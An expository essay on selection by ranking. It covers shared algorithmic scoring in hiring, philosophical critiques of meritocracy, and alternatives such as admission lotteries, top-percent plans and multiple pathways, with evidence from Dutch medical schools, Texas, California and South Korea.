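Shared scoring can also lead employers to choose worse people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each hire one person, one after the other. Each can use its own ranking or a more accurate one available to both. In some cases, each employer does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, but the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own rankings. This happens because, when both use the shared ranking, the second employer has no new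 information about the candidates the first one passed over.

Suppose three candidates compete for two jobs, and each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely. Such a ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. If both employers use the same ranking, the best candidate ends up without a job 14 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if they use two separate rankings of equal accuracy. The shared ranking therefore has to be more accurate than the separate ones to do as well.

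The loss is limited when employers can choose which ranking to use. Hedden and Raghavan report that employers then achieve at least half of the best possible result, and usually come much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that shared scoring does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it studies.

A shared score can even do better than separate ones if it combines their information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose scores had a reliability of 0.8. Employers hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate scores. They did almost as well when each used its own score, and worst when they all used a single unaveraged score. But someone would have to gather every employer's information to calculate the average, which may be impractical.

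The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive is that shared software may fail to learn from its mistakes. If it underrates a good candidate, every employer may reject her, and nobody finds out how well she would have done. If employers used different software, at least one would be more likely to hire her. A shared system could instead give unfamiliar candidates a bonus, as Li and colleagues' algorithm did, though employers may not want to take risks that mostly benefit other companies.

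Some applicants gain from shared scoring. In Castera and colleagues' model, agreement between colleges lowers their cutoffs, so an applicant does best when colleges agree about everyone else but disagree about her. Shared scoring can also reduce the advantage of people with the time and money to apply widely. An extra application gives them a new chance when employers judge independently, but adds little when all employers use the same score.

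Discrimination may also be easier to find in shared software. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single ranking directly determines who gets hired, whereas outcomes from many separate rankings are hard to trace. The pymetrics study supports them. Bommasani and colleagues could run the same 939 people through hundreds of models, which nobody could do with hundreds of recruiters. They could do this only because pymetrics agreed to share its data, and they worry that publishing the results will discourage other companies from sharing theirs. They suggest that lawmakers consider requiring access for researchers.

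### Harm from a ranking that is accurate

The philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that selection by rank could still do harm even if the scores were accurate, no group faced extra obstacles and every employer judged independently. People don't earn the talents they are born with, or the good fortune of living in a society that values them. LeBron James, for example, is lucky to live at a time when people love basketball. But the winners of a fair contest can easily believe that they deserve everything they get, and the losers that they have only themselves to blame. An applicant to the imaginary college can blame it for giving their place to an admissions officer's cousin, but not for rejecting them in a fair contest.

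Sandel supports part of this argument with surveys in which college graduates in several European countries were more prejudiced against less educated people than against other groups that people often look down on. The surveys are evidence that educated people look down on the less educated, but they don't show that fair contests are the cause, or that people treated each other with more respect when birth decided who got the best positions.

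In *The Meritocracy Trap* (2019), Markovits estimates that the extra money a typical rich family spends on a child's education, compared with a middle-class family, is worth as much as an inheritance of roughly $10 million. Much of this money pays for real skills, so a more accurate exam would reward the spending more reliably and give rich parents another reason to continue. Markovits thinks the contest harms the winners too, because they spend their childhoods preparing for it and their careers working very long hours. Researchers can measure how much families spend and what children gain from it, but whether parents should be free to pass on advantages this way is a question of values.

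The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy see ranking as a way of organizing society. Their book *The Ordinal Society* (2024) describes how companies record what people do, rank them and match them with jobs, loans and romantic partners. The ranking affects which opportunities people see, and their responses provide data for the next ranking. Fourcade and Healy suggest that "eigencapital," a single measure of a person's standing in the digital economy, may be emerging.

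*Every Relevant Detail*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, finds the book's account largely persuasive but asks what is wrong with such a society. Racial or gender inequality is unjust for the same reason with or without computers. Not every unequal result is an injustice, since some people are just more popular on dating apps. The review asks whether the book's objection is to the inequality itself or to the loss of chance and spontaneity in people's lives, because these problems would need different remedies.

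Other critics doubt that ranking has spread as far as the book suggests. In *The digitalizing process*, Chorev (2025) sees little evidence of a move toward a single ranking outside China, and asks why a credit card company and a university would want the same measure. In the same symposium, Greta Krippner notes that insurers still set prices largely by categories such as age, gender and marital status, despite much talk of scoring individual behavior. Chorev adds that collecting data about people can help them, as when India's biometric identity system let people without documents claim welfare benefits.

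### What would replace merit

The journalist and historian Adrian Wooldridge defended meritocracy in *The Aristocracy of Talent* (2021), partly by describing what came before it. Governments gave posts to relatives and clients of powerful people, and until 1871 rich men could buy officers' commissions in the British army. Wooldridge agrees that today's elite buys advantages for its children, but he sees this as a corruption of meritocracy. He proposes selecting on merit more rigorously and looking harder for talented children from poor families.

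Some of the evidence supports Markovits. When Broward County screened every child for its gifted programs, it found many qualified children whom parents and teachers had overlooked. Harvard could admit fewer weak applicants from rich families by ending its preferences for the children of alumni and donors. But neither change would do much about his concern that many rich applicants really are better prepared.

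Sandel accepts that employers should consider ability, just as someone who needs a plumber or a dentist should look for a good one. But he opposes making so much of a person's income and social standing depend on winning these contests. He wants people who don't win them to have decent and respected lives too.

As Green explains, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to arrangements in which some groups treat others as inferior, but accepts that an organization may need people in charge, provided that others can hold them accountable. A hospital can choose the best surgeon without treating her as a better person than the cleaner. Whether a society can select people for their skill without treating them as superior is partly an empirical question. If only very high pay and prestige persuade people to train for difficult jobs, reducing those rewards will also reduce the supply of good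 surgeons. If people would train for less, society could make the contest matter less without losing many good surgeons. Even then, people would disagree about how much inequality is acceptable.

Any other way of filling scarce places also rejects people. Seniority favors those who arrived first, and choosing by neighborhood favors people who can afford to live there. A lottery among qualified applicants gives each the same chance, but somebody still has to decide who is qualified.

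## Lotteries, thresholds and more places instead of finer ranking

How much a lottery changes depends mainly on who takes part in it. Suppose the imaginary college decides that 40 of its 100 applicants know enough mathematics to do well on the course, and fills its ten places by lottery from those 40. Each of them has a 25 percent chance, whether she came first or 40th. The college could instead admit the top five outright and fill the other five places by lottery from the ten applicants ranked 6th to 15th, who would each have a 50 percent chance.

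The table compares both lotteries with strict ranking, assuming that marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 and have a reliability of 0.8.

| | Strict ranking | Lottery near the cutoff | Lottery among the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for applicants ranked 1–5 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Chance for those ranked 6–10 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance for those ranked 11–15 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
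| Chance for those ranked 16–40 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| How many of the ten truly best get in | 6.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Average real ability of those admitted, in marks above the average applicant | 16.8 | 16.1 | 9.3 |

The college loses very little from the lottery near the cutoff, because it only reshuffles people the exam could barely distinguish. It loses ten times as much from the wider lottery. The college might still accept that loss if all 40 would finish the course and do the same work afterwards, just as a licensing office doesn't care which safe drivers get a license. The loss is harder to accept if the best mathematicians would achieve far more with the place than the 40th would.

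Both lotteries still have cutoffs. The applicant ranked 41st gets no chance, although she may be as good as the one ranked 40th. To address this problem in choosing research proposals, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) recommends a rule that limits how much any one score can change a candidate's chances. At the college, for example, the chance of a place might rise steadily from zero at 65 marks to certainty at 75, so that each extra mark would add ten percentage points. Another method, in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), estimates a range for each candidate's quality and uses the draw where the ranges overlap. People may find this method harder to understand than a single threshold.

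A lottery can't make the winners more diverse, on average, than the people who enter it. Suppose 50 of the college's applicants come from well-funded schools and 50 from other schools, with average marks of 56 and 50. Strict ranking gives the first group about seven places and the second about three. With a standard of 56 marks, 25 applicants from the first group and 15 from the second qualify, so the wider lottery gives the first group about six places and the second about four, on average. In roughly one year in six, though, luck alone would leave the second group with two places or fewer.

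### The argument from uncertain predictions

Some supporters of lotteries would use them for more than settling ties. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness requires giving them equal chances. Broome thought it implausible that a patient with a only slightly weaker claim should have no chance. He therefore proposed a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances but people with weaker claims still have some chance.

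Jain and colleagues add that software can only estimate how strong someone's claim is. In a dataset used to predict Americans' incomes, 95 percent of people have the same recorded characteristics as both a high earner and a low earner. Always picking the people with the highest predictions assumes that the software can tell such people apart. If several employers do this with similar software, they reject the same people each time.

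The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. Jain and colleagues illustrate his point with two patients, one with a 99 percent chance of surviving after a transplant and one with a 1 percent chance. If the second patient won the lottery, few people would call the result fair. They propose giving some places outright to the strongest candidates and filling the rest by lottery from those near the cutoff, as the college did with its ten applicants.

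They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, using software to pick the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Without a lottery, about 63 percent of the people it picked stayed out of work that long. Filling half the places by a lottery among people near the cutoff lowered that figure by less than one percentage point. The researchers also tried a more selective method. They trained 11 versions of a model on different parts of the data, gave places to people whom every version picked, and held a weighted lottery among those whom only some versions picked. With one type of model, this filled 32 percent of the places by lottery and lowered the success rate by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery near the cutoff.

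In simulations with more than two decision-makers, Jain and colleagues could cut the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected by over 20 percent, while lowering the expected quality of the choices by about 2 percent. However, Hedden and Raghavan's reply to critics of shared scoring also applies to lotteries if the number of jobs is fixed, because a lottery then changes who goes without a job but not how many people do.

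### Dutch medical schools bring back the lottery

Until 2000, Dutch degree programs with limited places had to fill them by lottery. After that, they could choose up to half of their students by their own criteria, and in 2017 the government abolished the lottery because people thought it unfair, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Minister wants institutions to better explain selection procedures* (2025). In the medical lottery, applicants with a school average of at least 8 out of 10 got in directly, and the chances of the others rose with their grades.

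Full selection favored applicants who already had advantages. *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education* reports that under it, applicants from the richest tenth of households had 1.28 times the odds of admission of other applicants, and children of health professionals had 1.27 times. If another applicant had a 30 percent chance of admission, odds 1.28 times as high would mean about a 35 percent chance. Some families also paid for training in the selection tests. In a letter to the lower house of parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the education minister gave these concerns as reasons for allowing lotteries again from September 2023, but said that lotteries were not a perfect solution.

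Twenty-six programs used a lottery in 2025–26, including medicine at Groningen. For 2026–27, the University of Amsterdam is filling its 342 places in medicine by a draw in which grades don't count. Utrecht University's *Reglement selectie en loting bachelor Geneeskunde* (2025) reserves 59 of 297 places for the applicants with the best test results, and a notary supervises a draw for the rest. Everyone must prepare for the tests and take them, even though most applicants' scores will not affect their chances.

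Under the old system, applicants whom a medical school had rejected could still get in through the lottery, which allowed an unusual comparison with the students it had selected. In *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students*, Vos, Wouters and colleagues (2019) followed 1,050 students who entered a medical school in Amsterdam from 2006 to 2009. The school first scored applicants' activities and motivation, then gave them academic tests.

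| How the student got in | Students | Degree in three years | Degree in four years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the school | 416 | 64% | 81% | 7% |
| Rejected after the tests, then lottery | 57 | 51% | 79% | 4% |
| Rejected after the first step, then lottery | 169 | 57% | 80% | 8% |
| Withdrew from selection, then lottery | 42 | 43% | 71% | 17% |
| Applied only for the lottery | 366 | 52% | 74% | 9% |

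The selected students did better than those who had applied only for the lottery, but not significantly better than those the school had rejected. Vos and colleagues conclude that the selectors' judgments mattered less than having a demanding procedure, which students at risk of falling behind tended to avoid. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only 57 students had failed at the second step, and their three-year graduation rate was 13 points lower than that of the selected students, a gap that might have been significant in a larger group. All the students also had similar school grades, so the study doesn't show what would happen if grades stopped counting.

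Other Dutch studies disagree. Stegers‐Jager (2017), in *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school*, reports that Rotterdam students admitted by lottery were 2.6 times as likely to drop out as selected students. But a study of several medical schools did not consistently find that taking part in selection predicted better grades or faster progress. The minister's answers to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), cite a Maastricht study that favored well-designed selection and a Groningen study that found small differences. Few medical students drop out anyway, so selection has little room to improve on the lottery. If Vos and colleagues are right, Utrecht's rule may keep most of the benefit of selection, because it still discourages applicants unwilling to prepare.

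Lotteries are less popular with applicants than with some reformers. *Inequality of opportunity in selection procedures limits diversity in higher education* describes an interview study of applicants to Dutch health programs in which no subgroup favored a lottery, weighted or unweighted. It also notes that the applicants are disproportionately well-off, largely because of their experiences at school, and that a lottery preserves this imbalance. A member of the Dutch House of Representatives objected that lotteries rest on "dumb luck" and sacrifice exceptionally talented pupils who have worked as hard as they could. This is a good argument against giving every applicant the same odds, but a weaker one against Utrecht's method, which admits the top scorers outright.

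A university can also lose good applicants if it adopts a lottery and others don't. Groningen's international business and psychology programs kept selection, and UKrant's *Three UG courses will switch to an unweighted draw* reports a fear that good students would go elsewhere if admission depended on luck.

### What lotteries do to effort

Opponents also worry that pupils will work less if better marks don't improve their chances. Whether that is a loss depends on what the work achieves. If everyone hires a tutor, the cutoff rises and the same people get in. In South Korea, families spend about 9 percent of their income on each child's education, mostly on private tutoring. *The Race for Elite Destinations* (Kim, 2026) found that this private spending did not measurably improve exam scores, careers or wages after controlling for other differences between families.

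Kim modeled the competition for sought-after careers, such as medicine, government and jobs at large companies, which have room for about 18 percent of each generation. In the model, giving everyone an equal chance at these careers would eliminate competitive spending and reduce output per unit of labor by only 0.7 percent. The richest fifth of families would lose because they could no longer buy an advantage. Kim also simulated lotteries limited to people above a threshold.

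| Share of the population in the draw | Families who compete | Spending on the contest, share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (no lottery) | 81% | 5.0% |
| 35% | 87% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 5.5% |
| 85% | 94% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A moderately wide draw makes the contest worse in this model, because families who had no chance of reaching the top now have a reason to compete for entry to the draw. At the imaginary college, too, an applicant ranked fifth could have less reason to hire a tutor, while one ranked 45th could have more. Kim cites another model of Korean admissions in which a draw above a cutoff reduced tutoring, but only by 7 to 11 percent.

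These are simulations, and no country has tried anything like the full version. The small loss of output also depends on Kim's finding that most of the spending produces no useful learning, which would not be true of ordinary schoolwork. Competition can demand more effort from some applicants than from others even where it doesn't change who gets in. In the model in *Strategic Ranking* (2021), strong applicants from the advantaged and disadvantaged groups have the same chance of admission, but those from the disadvantaged group have to work harder for it. Making admission more random narrows that gap in effort.

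### The top pupils at every school

A percentage plan still ranks pupils, but only against their own schoolmates. If the college's 100 applicants came from ten schools, ten from each, it could admit the best applicant from every school. It would then reject someone with 85 marks who came second at a strong school and admit someone with 65 who came first at a weak one.

Texas introduced such a plan in 1998, after a federal court had barred its universities from considering race. The plan guaranteed pupils in the top 10 percent of their high school class a place at any public university in the state. *Winners and Losers?* (2023), by Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein, compares pupils before and after the change at schools that had sent few people to the University of Texas at Austin, the state's most selective public university, and at schools that had sent many.

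Top pupils at schools that had sent few students to Austin became more likely to enroll in college and to graduate, and there was some evidence that they later earned more. Pupils just below the top at the traditional feeder schools lost access to Austin and went to less selective colleges, but their rates of college enrollment, graduation rates and earnings did not fall. This difference is the best evidence in favor of the plan. The displaced pupils had good alternatives, while many of those who replaced them did not. The study can't rule out small losses, and it didn't measure what the displaced pupils felt they had missed.

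California's plan produced larger estimated gains. From 2001 to 2011, the University of California gave the top 4 percent of pupils at each high school a large advantage in admission. In *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (2021), Zachary Bleemer compared applicants just above and just below that cutoff. At high schools with few opportunities, the plan moved more than 10 percent of applicants just above the cutoff from less selective colleges to selective campuses of the university. Although their average SAT score was at the 12th percentile of their new classmates, Bleemer estimates that the move raised their chance of getting a degree within five years by 30 percentage points and their early yearly earnings by up to $25,000. These figures apply only to the pupils whose college changed, and estimates for such a small group can be far off.

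Families can try to exploit the rule by choosing an easier school. Julie Berry Cullen, Mark Long and Randall Reback found in *Jockeying for Position* (2013) that some Texas pupils did so, tending to choose their neighborhood school over a more competitive magnet school. They typically displaced minority pupils from the top 10 percent. These choices weaken the plan, although they also put some strong pupils back into ordinary schools.

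So many pupils used the guarantee to attend Austin that the legislature let the university cap automatic admissions at 75 percent of its places for Texans. The university now sets the required rank each year according to the space available. For students entering in 2026, it tightened the requirement from the top 6 percent to the top 5 percent.

### Open standards and more places

An open standard admits everyone who meets it, so the number of places has to match the number of people who qualify. Dallas did this when it set a cutoff score for fifth graders and enrolled everyone above it in advanced mathematics. Most Dutch degree programs also have no cap on places and accept anyone with the right school diploma.

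Much of the selection in the Netherlands happens at other points, starting with school tracking, since university applicants normally need a diploma from the pre-university track. All Dutch universities also use some form of "binding study advice," under which students who earn too few credits in their first year must leave the program. Here, universities at least judge students on the actual course, and against a standard rather than each other.

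Suppose the imaginary college raises the money to teach all 40 qualified applicants. The contest ends if they mainly want to learn mathematics, or if employers need 40 more mathematicians. But if only ten jobs are open to graduates, they will compete for those jobs instead. Employers will have 40 people with the same degree and may start asking for top grades or a master's. Thirty more people will still have learned mathematics, and employers can judge them on three years of work instead of one exam. But some of them may regret the three years of study if they wanted the degree only for the job.

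Adding places can intensify a contest. Kim measures the effect by how many children couples choose to have, since a costly contest makes each child more expensive. Increasing places in sought-after careers from 18 to 50 percent of the population raises the average by 0.27 children per couple if the new places are as valuable as the existing ones, but by only 0.04 if they mostly dilute the value of the existing ones. In the second case, expansions of up to 30 percent slightly reduce the number of children, because more families think they have a chance and join the contest.

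Something like this happened in South Korea in 2024, when the government announced 2,000 more medical school places a year, in addition to the 3,058 it had allowed for almost two decades. The number of people registering for the university entrance exam after leaving high school rose to 161,784, the most in about 20 years. Private academies advertised 136 medical-track programs for elementary school children. Tutoring was already growing, so the announcement may explain only part of this. The government restored the old limit for 2026, so we can't tell whether competition would have eased once the places had existed for some years.

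### Several routes to the same position

Joseph Fishkin thinks reformers should put less effort into perfecting the contest and more into creating ways around bottlenecks like college admission. *Algorithmic Pluralism* illustrates his argument with Bernard Williams's society of warriors. Suppose the society sends every child to an excellent warrior academy from birth, so that all have the same preparation. A child with a talent for writing or pottery still has no way to succeed, and a gifted fighter whom the test misjudges has no second chance.

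Fishkin rates a bottleneck's severity by how many people and opportunities it affects and by how strictly it applies. A degree is a mild bottleneck if one employer prefers it and a severe one if every employer requires it. He thinks a severe bottleneck can be a problem even when the requirement is justified. As a remedy, he proposes that people be able to pursue different goals and that fewer of the things they value depend on outranking others. He also wants several paths to lead to each position, with no single authority controlling all of them.

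The college could apply the third part by filling four places by exam, three from the top pupils at poorly funded schools and three from adults who had done well in its evening classes. Someone who panics in exams could then get in by another path. This works only if the paths reward different things. If a private tutor can improve an applicant's chances on all of them, rich families will buy help with each. The college still has only ten places, so adding paths changes who gets in without reducing the number of people it rejects, which is why Fishkin also wants fewer rewards to depend on rank. Some requirements should stay strict, because every surgeon needs to know how to operate, whichever path they took.

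The old Dutch system for medicine had some of these features. Applicants could get in through top grades, a medical school's own selection or a lottery, and those who failed the selection could still enter the lottery. In the Amsterdam study, 226 students got in by lottery after the school had rejected them, and 181 of them earned a bachelor's degree within four years.
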